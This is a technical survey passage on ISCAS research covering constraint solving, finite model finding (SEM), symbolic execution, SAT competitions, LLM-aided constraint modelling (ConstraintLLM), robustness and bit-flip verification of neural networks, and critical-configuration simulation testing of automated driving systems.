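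Take a multiplication table in which *x*·*x* = *x* for every *x*, and no entry occurs twice in any row or column. With two elements, 0 and 1, the law gives 0·0 = 0 and 1·1 = 1. The entry for 0·1 can't be 0, which is already in its row, or 1, which is already in its column. So no such table exists. With three elements, the same reasoning rules out 0 and 1 for the cell 0·1 and leaves only 2. Every other empty cell works the same way:

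| · | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

There are 19,683 ways to fill a three-by-three table with three symbols, but here the program never has to guess. It removes impossible values and follows up the consequences, a step called *constraint propagation*.

With four elements, propagation stops because 0·1 could be 2 or 3. If the program tries 2, propagation fills in the rest of the table, giving the rows 0231, 3102, 1320 and 2013. If it tries 3, it gets the same table with the labels 2 and 3 swapped, so the second search is unnecessary. A table with *n* elements can have up to *n*! relabelled copies, which is over 3.6 million for *n* = 10.

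*SEM* (Zhang and Zhang, 1995) describes a program of the same name that avoids many of these copies with a simple rule from Zhang Jian's earlier program, FALCON. Elements that the search has not yet used are interchangeable, so SEM tries only the lowest-numbered of them. For example, the cell 0·1 involves 0 and 1 but does not distinguish 2 from 3, so SEM tries 2 and skips 3. The rule takes almost no computation, but it stops helping once every element has appeared, and some copies remain. For structures with a single operation, *Complete Symmetry Breaking for Finite Models*, which cites *SEM*, instead describes how to compute extra conditions that allow exactly one table from each set of copies.

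SEM also works directly on the original expressions in the laws, simplifying them as it fills in the table's cells. Many other model finders translate the laws into formulas over true-or-false variables, such as "the cell 0·1 contains 2", and pass them to a SAT solver, which requires breaking up nested expressions. The associative law (*x*·*y*)·*z* = *x*·(*y*·*z*) has three variables, but naming each intermediate product adds three more, so a ten-element table needs a million instances of the law instead of a thousand.

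Zhang and Zhang reported that SEM outperformed every other finite model generator they knew of on many test problems. They attributed this to the symmetry rule and to an implementation of propagation that rarely had to allocate new memory. *Constraint Solving for Finite Model Finding in SMT Solvers* (2017) credits SEM with pioneering model finding without translation, and describes its own method as closer to SEM's than to methods that translate.

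In verification, a finite model is mainly useful as a counterexample. The four-element table shows that the two laws do not force *x*·*y* = *y*·*x*, since 0·1 = 2 but 1·0 = 3, though the three-element table alone might suggest that they do. A search that finds no counterexample rules them out only up to the size searched.

### From program paths to inputs

The same kind of search can test ordinary programs. In *symbolic execution*, a tool runs a program with a symbol such as *x* in place of an actual input and records the condition for taking each branch. The conditions along one path describe exactly the inputs that make the program take it. A constraint solver then either finds such an input, which serves as a test case, or shows that the path can never run. Zhang's research on test data for C programs combines symbolic execution with constraint solving.

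A program that sets *y* to |*x*| as process *B* does, and reports an error if *y* < 0, has two paths to the error. One requires *x* ≥ 0 and *x* < 0, which is impossible. The other requires *x* < 0 and −*x* < 0, which is also impossible for mathematical integers. But an ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and wraps around when a result is too large. The lowest value, −2,147,483,648, has no positive counterpart, so negating it gives the same negative number, and the error can occur. The proof that *A* and *B* are equivalent would need the same check before anyone applied it to real code.

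A solver can find this input by *bit-blasting*, which replaces arithmetic with true-or-false conditions on the bits. Zhang and colleagues published an improved form of bit-blasting for nonlinear integer arithmetic in 2023. The larger difficulty for symbolic execution is the number of paths. Twenty independent branches give over a million paths, and a loop may give infinitely many, so in practice the method often finds faults without proving that none are left.

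*Solution counting* counts the inputs that follow a path, which gives the probability of taking it if all inputs are equally likely. In the Java example, exactly one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs triggers the error, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. For real-valued inputs, the method measures a volume instead. The SMT Workshop in July 2026 included a talk by Shaw, Sarkar and Meel on computing such volumes efficiently.

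### Recent solvers at the institute

Cai Shaowei leads much of the current solver work at ISCAS. According to ISCAS's *Workshop on SAT/SMT and Model Checking* (2025), Cai has won more than ten gold medals in SAT and SMT competitions, and chip-design software companies use his solvers. Cai and Zhang Jian have worked together, for instance on a short 2023 paper about whether neural networks can learn to solve MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible.

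Most modern SAT solvers guess the value of a variable, propagate the consequences and, when they reach a contradiction, add a new condition that rules out the guesses responsible. They occasionally restart, dropping the current guesses but keeping what they have learned. *Cold Restart Technique for CDCL Algorithms* (Zhang, Chen and Cai, 2026) proposes restarts that also discard some of the learned information, in case it is keeping the solver in an unpromising part of the search.

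The same three researchers and Qian Yuhang entered a parallel solver in the 2025 SAT Competition. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) ranks it third in the parallel track, with 331 of 400 problems solved against 337 for the winner, MallobSat. The ISCAS solver solved 172 of the problems that have a solution, more than either solver ranked above it, but only 159 of those that have none, compared with MallobSat's 168. In verification, a solution usually represents a fault, so the ISCAS solver was relatively better at finding faults than at proving that there are none.

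Symmetry, which SEM's main shortcut exploits, is still important for speed. In 2026 a new version of Mallob won the parallel track with 300 problems solved, 18 more than the runner-up. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) explains that this version used a tool called Satsuma to break symmetries before the search. The winning entry in the sequential track also included Satsuma.

ISCAS has also used solver technology to build model checkers. Yang Qiusong's group developed rIC3, which checks hardware designs by using many small SAT queries to build an invariant. ISCAS reports that rIC3 ranked first in two tracks of the Hardware Model Checking Competition the first time it took part.

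Someone has to write down the conditions before any of these solvers can work on them. *ConstraintLLM* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this step. Zhang Jian is one of the paper's two corresponding authors, and his address combines SKLCS with the "Key Laboratory of System Software". The cold restart paper, published six months later, gives only the newer name, so the change is probably well advanced.

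ConstraintLLM writes programs for *constraint programming*, which has ready-made conditions for common patterns. "No repeated entry in this row", for example, is a single condition called AllDifferent. The system works in several steps:

1. A language model reads a problem in ordinary English and lists the types of condition it seems to need.
2. The system retrieves solved examples that need similar types, even if their subject is different. A factory schedule and a nurses' rota may have the same structure. It measures similarity by dividing the number of types two problems share by the number that occur in either.
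3. The model writes a program with these examples as a guide, and a conventional solver runs it.
4. If the program fails, the model receives the solver's feedback and an example of a similar mistake with its correction, then tries again, typically for up to four rounds.

An optional extra, "tree of thoughts", explores several ways of writing the program in parallel. Shi and colleagues tested the system on IndusCP, their new benchmark of 140 scheduling, packing, routing and similar tasks. Their fine-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 17.5% of the tasks by reasoning step by step from one example, 40.0% with the system, and 51.3% with tree of thoughts added. DeepSeek-V3, a general model about 21 times larger, solved 38.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.8% with the system but without tree of thoughts. Fine-tuning therefore didn't make up for the difference in size on IndusCP,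 the hardest benchmark in the test. The general models tested date from 2024, so current ones would probably score higher.

The solver guarantees only that an answer satisfies the conditions in the program. If the language model leaves out a rule about nurses' rest periods, the solver can return a schedule that breaks that rule. The benchmark catches many such mistakes because each task comes with two to five test cases, but a hospital with a new problem would have to write its own. Dong Yunmei's SAQ system, developed at the laboratory decades earlier, addressed the same difficulty of obtaining correct specifications, but Shi and colleagues do not cite it.

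## Checking neural networks and automated driving systems

Verification needs a specification, but for many neural networks nobody can write a complete one. For example, no formula defines which images show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore often check a narrower property, *local robustness*, which requires a network to give the same label to every input within a fixed distance of a given input. If a network labels a photograph as a stop sign, it should still do so when the pixels become slightly lighter or darker. Local robustness only requires the label to stay the same, so the label may still be wrong.

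### Why exact proof is hard

An image classifier computes a score *f*ᵢ(*x*) for each class *i* and picks the class with the highest score. A classifier that labels an image *L* is locally robust around that image, with radius *r*, if *f*ᵢ(*x*) < *f*_L(*x*) for every other class *i* and every image *x* in which no pixel differs from the original by more than *r*. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, each with a brightness level from 0 to 255. Even a radius of one level allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴, so no program can try them all.

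A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For any given choice of which neurons output 0, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But *N* neurons allow up to 2ᴺ such choices. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, explain that the verification problem is NP-complete, like SAT, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that it stays NP-complete when the network's numbers have a fixed, limited precision, as on real hardware.

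Verifiers save time by approximating. Suppose class A's score is ReLU(*x*) + 0.5 and class B's is ReLU(*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1. A always wins by 0.5. A checker that calculates a separate range for each score gets 0.5 to 1.5 for A and 0 to 1 for B, and because the ranges overlap, it can't rule out a win for B. The checker is sound but incomplete. *Branch and bound* handles this by splitting the problem whenever the approximation fails. Here it can treat *x* < 0 and *x* ≥ 0 as separate cases. Both scores are linear in each case, so their difference is easy to calculate.

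Each case may need further splits, so the method can still take exponentially long. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to skip many intermediate cases, which cut the average time by 17% to 30%. Their 500 test problems still came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

### DeepPAC

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* that formal tools at the time could typically handle networks with hundreds to thousands of neurons. ResNet50, a common image classifier, has almost 37 million hidden neurons. To handle networks of that size, their tool, DeepPAC, replaces certainty with a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"), which means that with a stated confidence, a claim fails on at most a stated fraction of cases.

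DeepPAC needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It works with the score differences Δᵢ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*_L(*x*), which are all negative as long as the label stays the same:

1. Draw *K* random inputs from the region around the original image and run the network on each.
2. For each rival class, fit a linear function *c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … to the score difference. Choose the coefficients that make the largest error on the samples as small as possible. This largest error is the margin λ.
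3. Find the highest value that the linear function plus λ reaches anywhere in the region. This is easy, because each pixel should take its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit otherwise.
4. If the result is negative for every rival class, report the network as robust. If not, run the network on the worst input from step 3, which may be an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly to change the label.

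In a small example from the paper, the network has two classes and two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The fitted function is −22.4051 + 2.800*x*₁ − 9.095*x*₂, with a margin λ of 9.821. The function is highest at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, where adding the margin gives about −0.69. The network passes because this value is negative.

The fit in step 2 uses *scenario optimisation*, a technique from control engineering. Ideally, the margin would hold for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, but the technique enforces it only on a random sample. A theorem relates the size of the sample to the guarantee:

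ε ≥ (2/*K*)(ln(1/η) + *m*)

Here ε is the fraction of the region on which the error may exceed λ, 1 − η is the confidence, and *m* is the number of unknowns in the fit. The small example has four unknowns (three coefficients and λ). With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, it needs 2,182 samples.

An MNIST image needs far more samples. For one rival class, 784 pixel coefficients, a constant and λ make 786 unknowns, so *K* must be at least 200 × (6.908 + 786), or about 158,600. Fitting all nine rival classes together with a shared margin involves 9 × 785 + 1 = 7,066 unknowns (the paper prints 7,065) and over 1.4 million samples. Even with ε relaxed to 0.4, the fit had more than 630,000 constraints and ran out of memory at 10 GB.

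DeepPAC avoids this by working in stages. It fits all the coefficients roughly on a first sample, then fixes most of them and refits only the largest on a fresh sample. The number of samples the theorem requires depends only on the unknowns in the later fit, so 8,000 fresh samples are enough for 32 coefficients and the margin. Another 1,582 samples are enough to set a shared margin for all the classes, because that margin is then the only unknown. For large photographs, DeepPAC first gives neighbouring pixels in each block the same coefficients, then splits the blocks that matter most.

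### Radii and running times

The experiments compared DeepPAC with four other tools on 20 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. ERAN, a sound verifier, gives a lower bound on the true robustness radius by finding a radius within which the label provably cannot change. The attack algorithm PGD gives an upper bound by finding a radius at which the label does change. On the 12 MNIST networks, DeepPAC's estimates mostly fell between these bounds. PROVERO, a statistical tool that checks only the labels of random samples, usually gave a radius above 100 brightness levels, even though PGD had found adversarial examples much closer to the original image. The fourth tool, DeepGini, ranks test inputs by how uncertain the network's prediction is, and DeepPAC tended to give smaller radii to inputs with uncertain predictions.

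DeepPAC estimated radii of 1 to 17 levels for five CIFAR-10 images and three larger networks. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 changed each estimate by at most one level.

Li and colleagues used DeepPAC to check two versions of ResNet50 on ImageNet at a radius of four levels. On a subset with ten classes, it reported 30 of 50 images as robust for one network and 29 for the other, taking about 29 minutes per image on a desktop computer. PGD found only one adversarial example for each network, so around 20 images per network had neither a guarantee nor a known attack. With all 1,000 classes, a faster but less accurate version of DeepPAC took 13 minutes per image and reported 10 of 50 images as robust for one network and 6 for the other. PROVERO had taken about 36 minutes per image for other ImageNet networks, on a much more powerful graphics processor.

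DeepPAC can also check a network that its owner keeps private. The researchers sent a picture of a dandelion to Baidu's image recognition service, with a radius of five levels. DeepPAC could not report the service as robust for this picture, and the worst input from step 3 was a real adversarial example, which the service labelled "sky".

### Random inputs and chosen ones

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, not at random. With ε = 0.01, the margin may fail on 1% of the region, which for MNIST at a radius of one level could mean about 10³⁷² images. Making ε smaller doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an attack works only if each of the 784 pixels is in a particular half of its range. Such inputs take up about one part in 10²³⁶ of the region, so random sampling has almost no chance of finding them.

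Li and colleagues accept that their guarantee is weaker than a proof but argue that it is stronger than earlier statistical guarantees. Guarantees like PROVERO's limit how often the label changes on random inputs. DeepPAC instead requires the linear model plus its margin to stay negative everywhere in the region, including the corners, where an attacker is likely to look. The researchers prove that any network that passes this test also meets the older condition.

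The difference can be large. Suppose Δ(*x*) is −100 plus the sum of 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1. For random inputs, the sum is usually within about 30 of zero and exceeds 100 less than once in a billion tries, so a tool that checks only labels would classify this network as robust. But if every input is 1, Δ(*x*) is 684 and the label changes. DeepPAC would find this case because its fitted line shows that Δ(*x*) rises with each input, even though none of the samples changes the label.

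This argument depends on the network being nearly linear in the region. If its scores bend sharply near a corner, the samples may not show it, and the guarantee permits the error. The comparison with PGD suggests this was uncommon in the networks tested. DeepPAC is therefore good for estimating robustness, but it can't certify that an attack will fail.

### Flipped bits in quantized networks

Fu Song and colleagues kept the exact guarantee and worked with much smaller networks. They studied attacks on the networks' stored parameters. A *quantized* network saves memory by storing each parameter as a small whole number, often with 8 bits. An attacker can sometimes flip one of these bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit parameter can change its value from 85 to −43.

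Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present BFAVerifier, a tool that checks every input in a region against every possible flip of up to a set number of bits in any one parameter. An 8-bit parameter has 162 possible flips of up to four bits, so checking each flip separately in a network with 50,000 parameters would take 8.1 million checks. BFAVerifier instead calculates which outputs could result from ranges that cover the altered values. It does this by extending DeepPoly, a method that puts linear bounds on each neuron. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the ranges. It then passes any parameters it could not verify to Gurobi, a commercial solver, as an exact problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. For ReLU networks, the combination is sound and complete given enough time.

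On a sample of parameters from all the 8-bit digit networks, the range method took 14.8 hours of graphics processor time, compared with 488 hours for checking the flips separately. The full tool decided all 2,160 tasks on 12 small digit networks, some as safe and some as vulnerable. With a limit of one hour per task, it got these results on other networks:

| Network | Tasks | Proved safe | Attack found | Out of time |
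|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 6 layers of 50 neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The collision avoidance result is striking because all these networks met their specifications before any bits were flipped. But the range method proved at least 98% of those networks' parameters safe on average, so an engineer could concentrate on protecting the rest. The largest network in the table has about 130,000 parameters, and ResNet50 has roughly 200 times as many. The proofs also assume that the attacker changes only one parameter. Covering every pair of parameters in the largest network would mean checking more than eight billion combinations.

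### Testing automated driving

An automated driving system combines perception, planning and control, and has to deal with other traffic. Zhang Jian, Yan Rongjie and Li Changwen test such systems in simulation instead of trying to prove them safe. They developed their method, critical configuration testing (CCTest), with Joseph Sifakis of the VERIMAG laboratory in Grenoble, who shared a Turing Award for model checking.

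A simulated test can mislead in two ways. If another car cuts in too late for anyone to brake, a crash is not the autopilot's fault. If the other car is far away, even a careless autopilot will pass. CCTest therefore calculates the hardest situation that the car can still handle. Suppose a car is standing 8 metres before a merge and can accelerate and brake at 4 metres per second squared. It takes 2 seconds to reach the merge, arrives at 8 metres per second and needs another 8 metres to stop. If an approaching vehicle is travelling at the speed limit of 15 metres per second, the car can safely go first only if that vehicle is at least 30 metres from the merge and the road beyond the merge is clear for 8 metres. Otherwise it should wait. (This ignores the length of the vehicles.)

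The tests vary the two distances around these critical values. Since the car always has a safe option, every crash is a failure of the autopilot. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) applied the method to four autopilots made of separate modules and found that most accidents happened because the autopilot overestimated what the car could do when it switched from waiting to going.

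Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared those four with four "end-to-end" autopilots, in which a neural network does most of the work from camera image to driving decision. The table gives the share of test cases in which the autopilot failed at the switch from waiting to going:

| Autopilot | Design | Merge | Intersection with yield signs |
|---|---|---|---|
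| Apollo | modular | 0.8% | 55.4% |
| Autoware | modular | 18.0% | 61.2% |
| Carla | modular | 9.0% | 47.5% |
| LGSVL | modular | 31.5% | 58.1% |
| InterFuser | end-to-end | 5.1% | 65.5% |
| MILE | end-to-end | 9.5% | 60.3% |
| Transfuser | end-to-end | 6.8% | 71.5% |
| LMDrive | end-to-end | 2.5% | failed at all distances from some starts |

These are failure rates on deliberately difficult tests, so they don't show how often the autopilots would crash in ordinary traffic.

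All four end-to-end autopilots also failed some tests with more room after passing with less, which is more troubling for anyone who wants a guarantee. Each did so in at least one type of scenario, at rates from 1.7% to 7.3%. Apollo was the only modular autopilot to do this, in 3.9% of lane-change tests. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when the researchers added a second car behind the first, which should have made no difference. Engineers often assume that a system that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. When that isn't true, a few hard tests can't replace many easy ones, and the four researchers conclude that strong enough guarantees are currently impossible.

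CCTest can miss failures that ordinary tests would catch. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), InterFuser passed nearly all the traffic-light tests, but a closer look showed that it drove through red lights. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing driving systems, still considered CCTest highly valuable and close to their current work.

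Yan also works on *runtime monitoring*, which watches a system as it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. For an object detector, a monitor might flag a car that vanishes from one video frame and returns in the next. Yan's papers on this include one from 2021 and one from 2026 that uses patterns in space and time. A monitor can catch faults that testing missed, but it doesn't prove the detector is correct.

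The software testing and analysis group, whose members include Zhang Jian and Yan, also lists a 2026 paper on validating general-purpose robots by searching for violations of a temporal logic specification. Judging by the titles of its recent papers on language models, the group uses the models as tools, for example to analyse code, or tries to improve their reasoning. None of the titles mentions verifying a language model.

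### Links to the older work

Four of DeepPAC's six authors, Li Renjue, Yang Pengfei, Xue Bai and Zhang Lijun, listed SKLCS as their affiliation, but the main technique came from control engineering. The paper cites an earlier use of scenario optimisation to verify black-box systems that change continuously over time. That work is close to the laboratory's research on hybrid systems, though DeepPAC does not use Duration Calculus or Hybrid CSP. Zhang Lijun earned a doctorate at Saarland University in Germany. Xue earned one at Beihang University and later worked at the University of Oldenburg, where Martin Fränzle, once a student in the ProCoS project, is a professor. DeepPAC also cites a 2021 paper by Zhang Jian and colleagues on a weakened form of robustness, so two groups at the institute were pursuing similar ideas at the same time.

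Fu Song began researching quantized networks at ShanghaiTech University, before moving to ISCAS. According to Song's *Curriculum Vitae*, Song completed a doctorate in Paris in 2013, with a thesis on model checking and malware detection, and joined ShanghaiTech in 2016. Song published work there on verifying quantized networks in 2022 and 2023 with Zhang Yedi, a doctoral student who became the first author of the bit-flip paper. Song is that paper's only author from ISCAS, and lists both SKLCS and the Key Laboratory of System Software as affiliations. Song's connections with other researchers at ISCAS are indirect. Song shared two grants with Zhang Lijun from 2016, and edited a journal issue on formal methods with Zhan Naijun. Cao, Song and Zhan (2024) describe Zhan as the executive director of SKLCS in *Preface to the Special Issue on Formal Methods and Applications*.

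The driving research has the strongest personal links to the laboratory's earlier work, although its 2025 papers give only the newer laboratory name. Zhang Jian moved into it from constraint solving and software testing. Yan's early papers include one on timed automata and one on model checking, written with Tang Zhisong, who proposed the XYZ system. By 2010 Yan was working with Sifakis on using invariants to verify component-based systems. CCTest, however, uses vehicle physics and simulation rather than a model checker or one of Zhang's solvers.

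Wu Peng wrote a paper with Lin Huimin and Catuscia Palamidessi on symbolic bisimulation for probabilistic systems, and has since worked with Zhang Jian and Yan on the robustness of object detectors.
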